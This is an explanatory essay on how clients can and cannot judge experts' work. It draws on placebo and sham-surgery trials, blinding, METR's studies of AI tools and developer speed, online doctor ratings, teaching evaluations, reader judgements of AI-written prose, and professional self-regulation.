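The belief that placebos are powerful goes back largely to Henry Beecher. According to *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?*, he collected 15 studies in 1955 and found that a placebo satisfactorily relieved 35% of their 1,082 patients. But that figure includes everyone who got better while taking a placebo, whatever the cause. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* reports that Kienle and Kiene reviewed this literature in 1997 and concluded that natural recovery, regression to the mean and other treatments could explain most of the reported effects. When Krogsbøll and colleagues searched the *BMJ* medical journal's website for "placebo effect" in 2008, 90% of the articles still mistook all improvement on a placebo for an effect of the placebo.

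Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2022), in *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, avoided it by using only trials that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to no treatment. They had data from 202 such trials, published up to early 2008 and covering 60 conditions. In the trials that measured outcomes on a scale, placebos improved patient-reported outcomes by 0.26 standard deviations and observer-reported outcomes by 0.13. They improved pain by 0.28. If the standard deviation on a ten-point pain scale is about two points, that is a little over half a point, much less than the man with the bad back improved while waiting a week.

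In trials that only recorded whether patients had a bad outcome, such as still being in pain, a placebo cut the risk by about 7%. If 50 out of 100 untreated patients had the bad outcome, roughly 46 or 47 would have had it with a placebo.

The effects behind these averages varied widely. Four similar acupuncture trials by overlapping groups of researchers found a large effect of sham needles on pain (0.68), while three other pain trials found little or none (0.13). Effects were larger when the placebo was something physical, such as a sham procedure, and when the researchers hadn't told patients that they might get a placebo. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche conclude that placebos have no important effects in general. They say placebos may help with pain and nausea, but that such an effect is hard to distinguish from biased reporting. They judged only 16 of the trials to have a low risk of bias.

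*Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?* reports a reanalysis that reproduced these placebo estimates in 27 of 28 comparisons. In the other comparison, the estimated effect was the same size but no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche calculated their estimates correctly, but much weaker evidence about biases in the trials themselves, because both teams used mostly the same trials.

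Laboratory experiments suggest that politeness doesn't fully explain why patients report feeling better after a placebo. Annoni (2013), in *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop*, describes one by the neurophysiologist Fabrizio Benedetti and his colleagues. They gave volunteers morphine on two days while a tight cuff made their arms hurt, and on a later day replaced the morphine with a placebo. The volunteers could still bear more pain than at the start, unless they also received naloxone, a drug that blocks morphine. If they had only been humouring the researchers, naloxone should have made no difference. In patients with Parkinson's disease, a placebo reduced muscle stiffness and the firing of nerve cells recorded through electrodes in the brain, although the effects were smaller and much shorter-lived than those of the drug. So placebo effects can be physical, but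 a client can't assume that they reach the organ that needs treatment, and in the asthma trial they didn't.

### Relief is also a benefit

A patient might reply that he went to the therapist because his back hurt, and now it hurts less. No measurement can show that he is wrong about his own pain. Even if the relief came from a placebo, he still got what he came for.

Ted Kaptchuk, who studies placebos at Harvard Medical School and was one of the asthma researchers, takes this reply seriously. In a trial that Annoni summarises, Kaptchuk and his colleagues assigned 262 patients with irritable bowel syndrome to a waiting list, to sham acupuncture from a practitioner who said as little as possible, or to the same sham acupuncture from a warm and confident one. After three weeks, the figures for felt improvement were 27%, 43% and 62%. The last was comparable to the figure for the two most commonly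 prescribed drugs, which can have life-threatening side effects. In another trial, 80 patients with the same condition received either no treatment or pills from a bottle labelled "placebo". Those who took the pills did better, even though they knew what they were taking. Politeness may have affected what patients reported in both trials, since the untreated patients knew they were getting nothing, but if a patient's main problem is discomfort, a kind practitioner seems to do some good.

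The patient is the authority on how much he hurts, but not on how much he would have hurt without treatment, because he never experienced that. Whether the treatment helped depends on the difference between the two. He can accurately report his pain last Monday and this Monday and still be wrong about how much the therapist helped him.

Relief may also be only one of the client's goals. Somebody with asthma wants to breathe more easily, but she also needs open airways, and *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, a notice from the American health agency that funded the trial, lists both as goals of treatment. A patient who feels fine after a placebo may put off taking the drug she needs. Even when a client wants only relief, she has an interest in knowing what caused it. If an operation relieves pain only because it is an impressive ritual, she has been overtreated,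 even if she is pleased, because she paid for a surgeon and accepted the risk of infection when something much cheaper and safer might have worked as well.

### Operations that surgeons believed in

In the late 1950s many surgeons treated angina, chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart, by tying off the two internal mammary arteries, which run behind the breastbone. The operation needed only a small cut and a local anaesthetic. The mammary arteries have small branches that connect with the heart's own arteries, so it was plausible that tying them off below the branches would push more blood towards the heart. *The Human Coronary Collateral Circulation, Its Extracardiac Anastomoses and Their Therapeutic Promotion* traces the operation back to 1939 and mentions later reports of consistent improvement.

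Some doctors doubted that the operation worked, and the small cut made this easy to test. A surgeon could make the cut, leave the arteries alone and sew the patient up. *Placebo in Surgical Research* describes how the doctor Cobb and his colleagues did this with some of a group of 17 patients, many of whom were too ill to work. The patients did not know they were in a controlled trial, which ethics committees would not allow today. *Historical evolution of the scientific investigation of the placebo analgesic effect* reports that in a similar trial by Dimond and colleagues, patients improved substantially after both the real operation and the sham. Some patients also did better on tests of physical performance, so the doctors weren't relying only on what patients told them. But when researchers looked for new blood vessels in the heart, they didn't find any.

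The trials were far too small to rule out a slight benefit, but surgeons had claimed a large one. Their experience didn't protect them from overestimating it. A surgeon who has operated on 500 people with angina has seen patients who came to him when their pain was bad, received an impressive treatment and had every reason to be grateful. He doesn't know what would have happened to them without it, and he wouldn't find out by operating on 500 more. Colleagues who reviewed his cases couldn't have corrected him, since they would have seen the same improvements.

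Surgeons later made the same mistake with worn, painful knees. In 2002 the surgeon Bruce Moseley and his colleagues published a trial of arthroscopic surgery, in which a surgeon rinses out the joint or trims damaged cartilage through small cuts. Some patients received only the cuts while the surgeon acted out the rest of the operation. Over the next two years, patients who had the real surgery reported no less pain than those who had the sham.

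Cardiologists treat a narrowed heart artery by threading a thin tube into it, widening it with a balloon and usually leaving a small metal mesh, called a stent, to hold it open. Unlike tying off the mammary arteries, this certainly lets more blood through. But until recently, according to NEJM Journal Watch, all the evidence that it relieved angina came from studies in which patients knew they had been treated. In 2017, ORBITA, the first trial to use a sham procedure, found that stents improved neither exercise tolerance nor chest pain more than the sham did, according to Cardiovascular News' *PCI improves angina symptoms without medication in ORBITA-2 trial*.

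The patients in ORBITA were taking a full set of drugs against angina, which may have left the stents little to improve. For a second trial, patients stopped these drugs. The American College of Cardiology's *ORBITA-2* (2023) reports that the researchers tracked symptoms for two weeks, assigned 301 patients to a stent or a sham procedure, and followed them for 12 weeks. This time the patients with real stents had less angina and, according to Cardiovascular News, could exercise for longer.

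The two trials are compatible, because a stent can relieve angina in somebody who takes no drugs for it and add little for somebody who already takes several. A patient who asks whether stents work should therefore also ask what the alternative is. ORBITA-2 leaves some questions open. The American College of Cardiology's *ORBITA-2* (2024) notes that the trial's patients had fairly mild angina and that few of them were women. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the benefit lasts. The trial does show that a sham-controlled test can also restore confidence in a treatment.

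### Control groups and blinding

Control groups and blinding deal with different reasons for improvement, so a client who reads that "a study showed" something should check which the researchers used.

| What the researchers compared | What can still look like a benefit |
|---|---|
| the same patients before and after treatment | all four reasons, and the assessor's hopes |
| treated and untreated patients, assigned at random | the placebo effect, polite reporting, the assessor's hopes |
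| real treatment and placebo, with the patients blinded | the assessor's hopes |
| the same, with the assessors blinded too | mostly chance |

Comparing treated patients with an untreated group accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean, because both affect the two groups equally. Assignment has to be random, because patients who choose treatment may be in more pain and so have more room to improve. The comparison can't account for the placebo effect or polite reporting, since untreated patients know they are untreated. Blinding accounts for these by keeping patients or assessors from knowing who received the real treatment, so that both groups have the same expectations and the same reason to be polite.

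Assessors need blinding because they have expectations too. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and that in each group of 100 patients 40 are clearly better, 40 are clearly no better, and 20 are unclear. An honest assessor who knows who received the treatment and believes in it might count 15 of the unclear cases as better in the treated group but only 5 in the other. He would then report that 55 patients improved with the treatment and 45 without it.

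Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured this bias in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012). They collected trials in which some assessors knew who had received the treatment and others, judging the same outcome, did not. On average, the assessors who knew made the treatment look substantially better. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as how well a wound had healed. Deaths and laboratory readings leave less room for such bias.

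Blinding can also fail. Patients may recognise a drug by its side effects, which is why Wechsler and colleagues asked their patients what they thought they had received. Some work, such as legal representation, is very hard to blind because clients know whether they have had a lawyer.

Even a perfect trial can't show that the dentist cleaned out this cavity properly, because it tests whether a kind of treatment, such as fillings or stents, helps patients like this one on average.

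### A blinded test for one patient

A patient can sometimes test a treatment on herself. In the asthma trial, each patient received every treatment several times in random order. This design, called a crossover, also works with a single patient.

Suppose the man with the bad back wants to know whether a painkiller his doctor prescribed helps him at all. If the doctor agrees, he could test it as follows.

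1. A pharmacist fills identical capsules with either the drug or an inert powder. She packs them for ten pairs of days, one of each kind per pair, and tosses a coin to decide which comes first. She keeps the list.
2. He takes one capsule a day. Every evening, he writes down his pain score and guesses which kind he took.
3. After 20 days he gets the list and counts the pairs in which he had less pain on the day with the drug.

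If the drug does nothing, each pair is like a coin toss, and he would see eight or more wins out of ten about 5.5% of the time. If the drug gives him the better day in four pairs out of five, he would see eight or more about 68% of the time. Eight wins are therefore fairly good evidence that the drug works for him, while six or seven are weak evidence either way. Three pairs, the number each asthma patient had, are too few for an individual, since a useless drug would win all three one time in eight. His guesses check the blinding. If he was nearly always right, he may have recognised the drug by its taste or a side effect, and expectation could have influenced his scores.

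Comparing neighbouring days in pairs accounts for natural recovery, because both days are at about the same stage of it. The test needs a complaint that lasts for weeks and a treatment that starts and stops working quickly. It doesn't work for a filling or an operation, because a patient can't switch between having it and not having it from day to day. If a drug takes three days to wear off, the patient has to use longer periods and ignore the first days of each. Where possible, he should add a measurement that doesn't depend on how he feels. Someone with asthma, for example, can measure how fast she breathes out with a cheap home meter.

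### Programmers who felt faster

Clients and workers also misjudge benefits outside medicine. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools made programmers faster. The researchers work at METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems.

The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed tasks that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, the researchers tossed a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI tools, which at the time mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers described every task before the toss, they couldn't save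 the easy ones for the AI.

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the results amount to the following.

| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers had spent months on both kinds of task and still got the direction of the tool's effect wrong. They could tell which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts correlated quite well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But to judge the tool, a developer who has just finished a task with AI has to compare it with the same task done without AI, which never happened. The man with the bad back likewise can't compare how he feels with how he would have felt without treatment.

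Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken less effort for less time, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear.

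The comparison shows that the developers misjudged the benefit of AI. It does not show that expectation caused the misjudgement, because they knew when they were using AI, so this was not a placebo trial. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, and the developers were working on large projects they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warn that beginners, or people starting a new project, might well have been faster with AI.

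The tools have improved a lot since then. METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the real gain was probably larger, because developers' reluctance to work without AI skewed the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Some potential participants refused to join, and a drop in pay to $50 an hour made refusing easier.

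The developers who felt faster in early 2025 were wrong, and those who had much the same feeling a year later were probably right, so neither group could have told from the feeling whether they were actually faster.

In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI in early 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive display of her data in a tenth of the time, even though she didn't need one. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Only two had public work to inspect, and METR was confident that both were overstating their gains. METR's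 own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they had learned from the earlier trial to distrust their sense of how much AI helps. METR acknowledges that they may now underestimate their gains.

Other researchers have tested the placebo effect of AI directly by giving people a sham AI. Thomas Kosch and colleagues asked people to solve word puzzles and told some of them that an AI would adapt the program to help them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard for everybody. People who believed they had an AI's help expected to do better, and afterwards they still thought they had. Agnes Kloft and colleagues tried to remove the effect by telling some participants that the AI would make them worse at a task, which was to tell letters apart. Even these participants expected to do well with the sham AI, so a study that warns its participants still needs a control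 group.

A company testing whether a new AI tool helps its staff can borrow from both kinds of experiment. Employees can list their tasks, toss a coin to decide whether to use the tool for each one, and record how long each takes. This costs little and doesn't rely on anybody's impression. To separate the tool's effect from the effect of excitement about it, the company also needs to give the comparison group something that seems new, such as the old tool with a new name and a redesigned screen.

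## What satisfaction scores and reviews measure

Someone choosing a dentist can read reviews from hundreds of earlier patients. Each patient may have misjudged how much the dentist helped, but if some overestimate it and others underestimate it, the errors should mostly cancel out in the average.

That works for some qualities of the work. In the example based on Emons's model, one car owner whose repair fails can't tell bad work from bad luck. But combining the results of 100 customers can reveal a careless garage, because it will have about 40 failures while a careful one will have about 5, and luck can't plausibly explain that difference.

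When clients can't judge the work at all, collecting more reviews doesn't help. If a mechanic fits unnecessary coolers in a hundred customers' cars, all of them still drive away in cars that run, and they may well leave good reviews.

### Heart surgeons and their stars

Five American states publish patient death rates for individual heart surgeons, so researchers can compare reviews with results. Okike, Peter-Bibb and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, found online ratings for 590 of the 614 surgeons in these reports. The average was 4.4 out of 5. The correlation between a surgeon's rating and the share of patients who died within 30 days of a bypass operation was −0.06. Better-rated surgeons had slightly lower death rates, but the correlation is so close to zero that it could easily be chance. The quarter of surgeons with the highest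 death rates and the quarter with the lowest both averaged 4.4 stars.

The death rates are risk-adjusted, because a surgeon who accepts very ill patients will lose more of them. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of dying, and the average of these risks is the surgeon's expected rate. Then

$$\text{adjusted rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}}{\text{expected rate}}\times\text{statewide rate}$$

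Suppose the statewide death rate is 2%. One surgeon loses 3 of 100 patients, but they were so ill that the model predicted 4 deaths, so his adjusted rate is 1.5%. Another surgeon loses 2 of 100, but the model predicted 1 death, so her adjusted rate is 4%.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against reviews than it looks, because both measurements contain a lot of luck. On average, 1.68% of patients died. If a surgeon with a true death rate of 1.7% operates on 100 patients of average risk, there is an 18% chance that none of them dies and a 24% chance that three or more die. Luck alone could therefore put the same surgeon in the best quarter or the worst. The ratings are also unreliable, because half of them came from four reviews or fewer, and a third from only one or two.

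Luck in either measurement pulls a correlation towards zero. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of the variation in ratings and in death rates that reflect real differences between surgeons, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Suppose surgeons' long-run average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.375 stars, and individual reviews of the same surgeon have a standard deviation of 1 star. With four reviews each, $R_1$ is 0.36. If true death rates have a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points and each surgeon does 100 operations, $R_2$ is about 0.25. The square root of $R_1R_2$ is then 0.3, so a true correlation of −0.2 would appear as −0.06, which is what Okike and colleagues found. With 590 surgeons, the 95% interval for their figure is about −0.14 to 0.02, so under these assumptions the true correlation could be anything from almost −0.5 to slightly above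 zero.

More reviews would make the ratings depend less on luck, but reviewers would still know little about a surgeon's death rate. About 98 in 100 patients survive surgery by an average surgeon, and about 97 survive surgery by one who is twice as dangerous. Most survivors of either would describe much the same experience, and the patients who died can't write reviews, though their families sometimes do.

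### What patients respond to

Other researchers have used measures of medical care that depend less on rare events such as deaths. Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, asked 236 frail older patients to rate their care and then checked, mostly in medical records, whether they had received the right care for 22 conditions. Patients who thought their doctors communicated well gave higher ratings, but the technical quality of the care made no significant difference to the ratings. The average rating was about 8 out of 10, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The patient satisfaction trap*, although patients had received the recommended care only 55% of the time. Patients usually don't know when their doctor has forgotten to order a test.

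Daskivich, Houman and colleagues (2017), in *Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality*, compared the ratings of 78 specialists on five websites with the opinions of other doctors and administrators and with performance scores, which included how many patients returned to hospital within 30 days. HealthExec's *Online ratings do not correlate to physician performance* reports no significant correlation between the ratings and the performance scores. Becker's Hospital Review's *Online physician ratings inaccurately indicate care quality study shows* reports that, depending on the website, 5% to 32% of the specialists in the bottom quarter for performance were also in the bottom quarter for ratings. Chance alone would give about 25%. The bottom quarter was about 20 doctors, so these percentages represent about one to six doctors.

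The websites gave doctors similar scores. A patient who looks up a doctor on a second site will probably find about the same score, which confirms only that patients like the doctor.

Much larger samples show that patients distinguish little between a doctor's qualities. *Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction* (Zhao, Luu and colleagues, 2020) analysed ratings of 212,933 American doctors and other providers with at least five reviews each. Patients had separately scored how far they trusted the doctor's decisions, how well he explained things, how well he listened and whether he spent enough time with them. The correlations between these four scores were between 0.95 and 0.98, which makes them nearly interchangeable. Scores for the office, such as cleanliness and friendly staff, also correlated with each other, but less closely with the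 scores for the doctor (about 0.8). Patients evidently distinguish the doctor from the office to some extent.

Zhao and colleagues think patients can't tell the finer qualities apart, since it's unlikely that almost every doctor is equally good at all of them. Some of the overlap may be real, because a doctor who takes his time can also listen and explain. But trust in the doctor's decisions is the only one of the four that concerns his medical judgement, and patients seem to base it on how he talks with them.

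### Did satisfaction kill patients?

In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, who had said how often their doctors listened, explained, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and had rated their care overall. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter cost 8.8% more to treat than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. The researchers could track deaths among 36,428 people, over an average of 3.9 years, and the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of dying than the least satisfied. These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, earlier health care and several measures of health.

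Overtreatment could explain this. Patients ask for scans and drugs they don't need, doctors who agree get better ratings, and some of the extra treatment does harm. Fenton and colleagues cite evidence for parts of this explanation, including a study in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for recent back pain.

But seriously ill people may also see their doctors more often, depend on them and feel grateful. They would then be more satisfied and more likely to die, without either causing the other. Fenton and colleagues reply that the most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and that the difference in deaths grew to 44% when they left out the sickest people. This only partly answers the objection, because their count of chronic diseases covered eight conditions and did not include cancer. A patient who felt well and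 praised her cancer specialist could have counted as healthy, although her spending and prescriptions would have given some sign of her illness.

The pattern of deaths doesn't fit the overtreatment explanation very well either. If satisfaction led to harmful treatment, the risk of death should rise steadily with satisfaction, but the two middle quarters had risks only 8% and 2% above the least satisfied, both well within chance. Brenda Sirovich, in a commentary quoted in the forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, points out that the difference in deaths was far larger than the difference in hospital stays or any other more immediate outcome. It's hard to see how a little more treatment could cause so many more deaths. The results show that very satisfied patients can have worse outcomes than dissatisfied ones, but they don't establish that satisfying patients causes deaths, and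 Fenton and colleagues themselves ask for caution.

### Evidence in favour of ratings

Other researchers have found that patients' opinions are linked to good care. In 2013 Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies and found consistent positive links between patients' experience and both safety and effectiveness, according to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning. Patients with better experiences had better health, were more likely to take their medicines and used more preventive care. The summary reports only "some evidence" of links with technical quality and harmful incidents.

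King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) looked at safety again in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* and got a less clear result. Of their 30 studies, seven found a consistent positive link, six found no link, and 17 had mixed findings. All six that found no link had measured overall satisfaction. King and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies was a randomised trial. But no study found that worse experiences went with better safety, and if there were no link, one would expect a few to find that by chance.

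Online reviews agree best with clinical measures when patients rate whole hospitals. In *A cross-sectional study assessing the association between online ratings*, Emmert, Adelhardt and colleagues (2015) describe a comparison of 10,274 online ratings with the records of English hospitals. Hospitals that more patients recommended had lower death rates and fewer readmissions, and cleanliness ratings were related to infection rates. For English family practices, ratings correlated only weakly with clinical measures (below 0.18).

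Part of the difference between hospitals and surgeons is probably statistical. In a related comparison, 146 English hospitals had 9,997 ratings, or about 68 each. In the surgeon example, a true correlation of −0.2 would appear as −0.06 with 4 reviews and 100 operations, but as −0.19 with 68 reviews and 10,000 operations. The same link between ratings and quality could therefore be easy to detect among hospitals but not among surgeons.

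The studies also measured different things. Doyle and colleagues included outcomes that patients partly control, and good communication can improve these directly. Patients who understand the instructions are more likely to take the right dose, and those who feel welcome to speak are more likely to mention that a pill is the wrong colour. Communication helps much less with how well a surgeon sews an artery. The respondents differ too, because a survey can sample patients at random, while online reviewers volunteer, often after a very good or very bad experience.

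Patients may also notice signs of a badly run hospital without understanding the medicine. A patient who rings for half an hour before anybody comes, for example, has noticed a real danger. King and colleagues describe a study in which patients gave fewer high ratings to hospitals where more nurses had given safety a failing grade. Emmert and colleagues studied 65 German practices and found that those with more patients per doctor got lower ratings on both websites they examined. Most of the other links they found appeared on only one of the sites, and some were probably due to chance because they compared 21 measures.

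Someone choosing a hospital can use a link between low satisfaction scores and infections without knowing what causes it, but a manager trying to reduce infections needs to know the cause. If short staffing causes both, training nurses to be friendlier may raise the scores without reducing infections.

### When learning feels like failing

Teaching is easier to study than surgery, because students can take a test. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned physics students at Harvard either to hear a polished lecture or to work on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the next topic. Students scored higher on a test after working on problems, but felt that they had learned more from the lecture. A good lecturer makes the subject seem easy, and students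 can mistake the lecturer's fluency for their own understanding. When they struggle with a problem, they feel that they are failing to learn, even when the struggle is helping them learn.

A test at the end of a class doesn't measure how much students will remember, and they may forget what they learned. Scott Carrell and James West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exam and requires follow-up courses. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get good ratings, but those whose students did well in later courses tended to get worse ones. One explanation is that some professors prepare students narrowly for the exam, which students like at the time, while others teach a deeper understanding that helps them only later.

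Students can judge whether a professor is audible, prepared and fair. But they can only predict how much they will still know next year, and they do so when an easy course and a good one feel much alike.

### Trained and untrained readers

A client can at least see the whole of a piece of writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes a study in which 28 writers from leading American postgraduate writing programmes each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. AI models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task from the same instructions and samples. The judges were the same 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees. They saw one human and one AI passage without labels and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's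 original and chose the passage closer to its style. No writer judged their own work.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and repeated the comparison. The table gives the approximate share of choices that went to the AI passage. (The figures for ordinary prompting follow from the published odds ratios.)

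| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, ordinary prompting | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, ordinary prompting | 29% | 51% |
| Closer in style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. The gap between them on quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12.

General readers may have been partly wrong about style in the first set of passages, because they seem to have missed a resemblance to the original that trained readers could see. All readers had the original in front of them, so the question was partly one of fact. Trained readers agreed with each other fairly well (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while general readers hardly agreed at all (0.10) and split their choices almost evenly.

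Quality is different, because there is no original to compare with. In a related paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), the 131 lay judges explained their choices by saying that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. Trained readers wrote about voice, imagery and syntax. Ease of reading is a real merit, and it isn't a mistake to value it more than an original voice. A phrase that a trained reader has seen many times may also be fresh to someone else.

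But shared taste can't be the whole explanation, because general readers agreed with each other on quality even less than on style (0.08). They may have had different tastes or chosen carelessly. The trained readers' agreement doesn't prove they were right, because they had attended similar programmes and may have learned the same dislikes there. Under ordinary prompting, the more confidently detection software classed a passage as AI writing, the less likely they were to choose it. Clichés explained only about a sixth of this effect.

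Whose opinion a client should seek depends on what the work is for. A publisher who wants a short passage to please general readers should ask general readers. If she wants a convincing imitation of a particular author, she should ask people who know how to compare styles. This choice doesn't arise in bypass surgery. A patient may prefer a friendly surgeon, but patients and experts agree that the patient should survive.

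### Questions that clients can answer

Clients can judge well whether the dentist let them finish a sentence, how long they waited, how much the treatment hurt, whether the waiting room was clean and whether the bill matched the quote. They can also report later whether the leak or the toothache came back. But they are poor judges of whether the work was necessary, whether the expert left out something the client had never heard of, and how large a rare risk was.

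Survey writers can limit their questions to what clients know. Customers can answer "Did the leak come back within a month?" from experience, but they have to guess at "How good was the repair?", and the mechanic's manner may well influence the guess. A garage that asks every customer about the leak, not just those who volunteer, learns whether its repairs fail 5 times in 100, as careful work does, or 40 times, as careless work does. Chang and colleagues recommend combining patients' ratings with a separate assessment of technical quality. RAND (2006), the research institute that led their study, quotes Chang as saying that this means looking at medical records.

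Someone reading reviews can skip the stars and look for descriptions of events. If ten patients mention that a dentist readily handed over their X-rays, she can probably get hers too and take them to somebody who knows how to read them.

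## Having other experts check the work

A second dentist who looks at the X-ray can form his own view of the tooth and compare it with the first dentist's. Goldman calls this *calibration*, a term he takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In direct calibration, a scientist judges a colleague by how well his answers match her own. In indirect calibration, she relies on the judgment of other scientists she has already tested this way. A layperson can't take the first step, because she has no opinions about tooth decay that she trusts enough to judge a dentist by.

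Calibration doesn't catch mistakes that both experts share. If a scientist makes the same mistake as her colleague, his answer will match hers, and she will think better of him for it.

### Why professions check themselves

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why medicine doesn't work like an ordinary market. Ideally, a patient could insure herself against treatment that fails, for example by paying the doctor according to how much she benefits, and it would then hardly matter that the doctor knows more. Without such insurance, society relies on substitutes. Patients expect doctors to put patients' welfare first, and doctors avoid looking like businessmen. In Arrow's day, they hardly advertised or competed openly on price. Because the patient can't inspect the work, she relies on a general belief in the doctor's ability.

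Licensing supports that belief. Arrow writes that a state can exclude everyone without a licence, certify qualified people but let others practise too, or leave the choice to buyers. He thought society plainly found the last option intolerable for medicine. But licensing restricts supply and removes cheaper options, like the feldshers of the Soviet Union, less highly trained medical workers who served mainly rural areas. Friedman and Kuznets had argued that restricted entry explained doctors' high incomes. Arrow accepted that doctors benefit from the restriction, but doubted that the public would have supported it for that reason alone.

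In a footnote, he reports R. Kessel's objection that a licence guarantees only training, not continued good performance as medicine changes. The dentist's licence may record a check that his peers made thirty years ago.

Arrow also noticed that a doctor's safest course is to give the treatment society currently regards as best. If he chooses another, even to save the patient money, he risks being accused of letting her down. This pressure protects patients from careless doctors as long as the standard treatment is good, but it gives doctors little reason to question the standard.

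The sociologist Eliot Freidson is more suspicious in *Theory and the Professions* (1989). He defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and their own work. Full control also requires that only members may supervise and evaluate the work. A profession has to persuade the state to grant this privilege, so its leaders argue that lay people can't judge such complex knowledge and must therefore trust members to discipline themselves and evaluate each other.

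The argument is at least partly true, but it is also very convenient for the profession. Outsiders who can't evaluate the work can't easily tell how seriously members evaluate each other either. Freidson thought professions' claims were "rarely, if ever, matched by their actual performance". He also complained that researchers knew a lot about professional schools and associations but little about how professionals did their daily work, and that professionals dominated the interpretation of the available data.

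*Same same but different* describes how he later defended professionalism, in which people with specialised knowledge organise their own work, as a "third logic" beside the market and bureaucracy. He did not conclude that customers or managers should take over. Those alternatives have the same difficulty, since most customers and many managers can't judge the work.

Powerful clients are better able to check expert work. Freidson cites a study of Chicago lawyers by Heinz and Laumann, who found that lawyers in large firms serving corporations had less power over their clients than less prestigious lawyers who served individuals and small businesses. One likely reason is that a corporation can employ its own lawyers to review the outside firm's work.

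### Standard work and colleagues who notice

Wentworth also points to peers to explain why outsourcing often succeeds. In the comments on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he says that the work is usually somewhat standardised, and that experts can tell, to some extent, when other experts are getting it wrong. Placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work. A simple will, for example, is a standardised document that thousands of people have bought, so lawyers have had many chances to learn how it fails.

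Wentworth's example of unstandardised work is an app that his uncle, who runs a septic business, commissioned to keep track of customers. The app was slow and buggy. A commenter, Simon Fischer, objected that nobody needs to write code to notice a slow program. Wentworth agreed, and said his uncle had noticed. But his uncle couldn't tell which developers were competent, so he didn't know whom to hire instead.

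Jonathan Paulson objected that Wentworth's argument proves too much. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone, he said, the head of Boeing could not design a modern plane, and Elon Musk could not build a Tesla from scratch, yet the products work fairly well. Wentworth replied that an executive only needs to be able to do each piece of the thinking, down to the level where he can buy standard products. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically met this condition and Cook doesn't, which would help explain why Apple has had no comparable success since. He expected Boeing's planes to be "wildly suboptimal".

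This reply is hard to test, because nobody can point to the much better plane that Boeing should have built. Paulson's examples also fit the other half of Wentworth's own explanation. At Boeing, one group of engineers calculates the loads on a wing, another bends a real wing until it breaks, and a regulator examines the results before airlines can carry passengers on the plane. The chief executive has to keep those checks working, which takes skill but not the ability to design a wing.

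Checks by other experts can fail when they depend on each other. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

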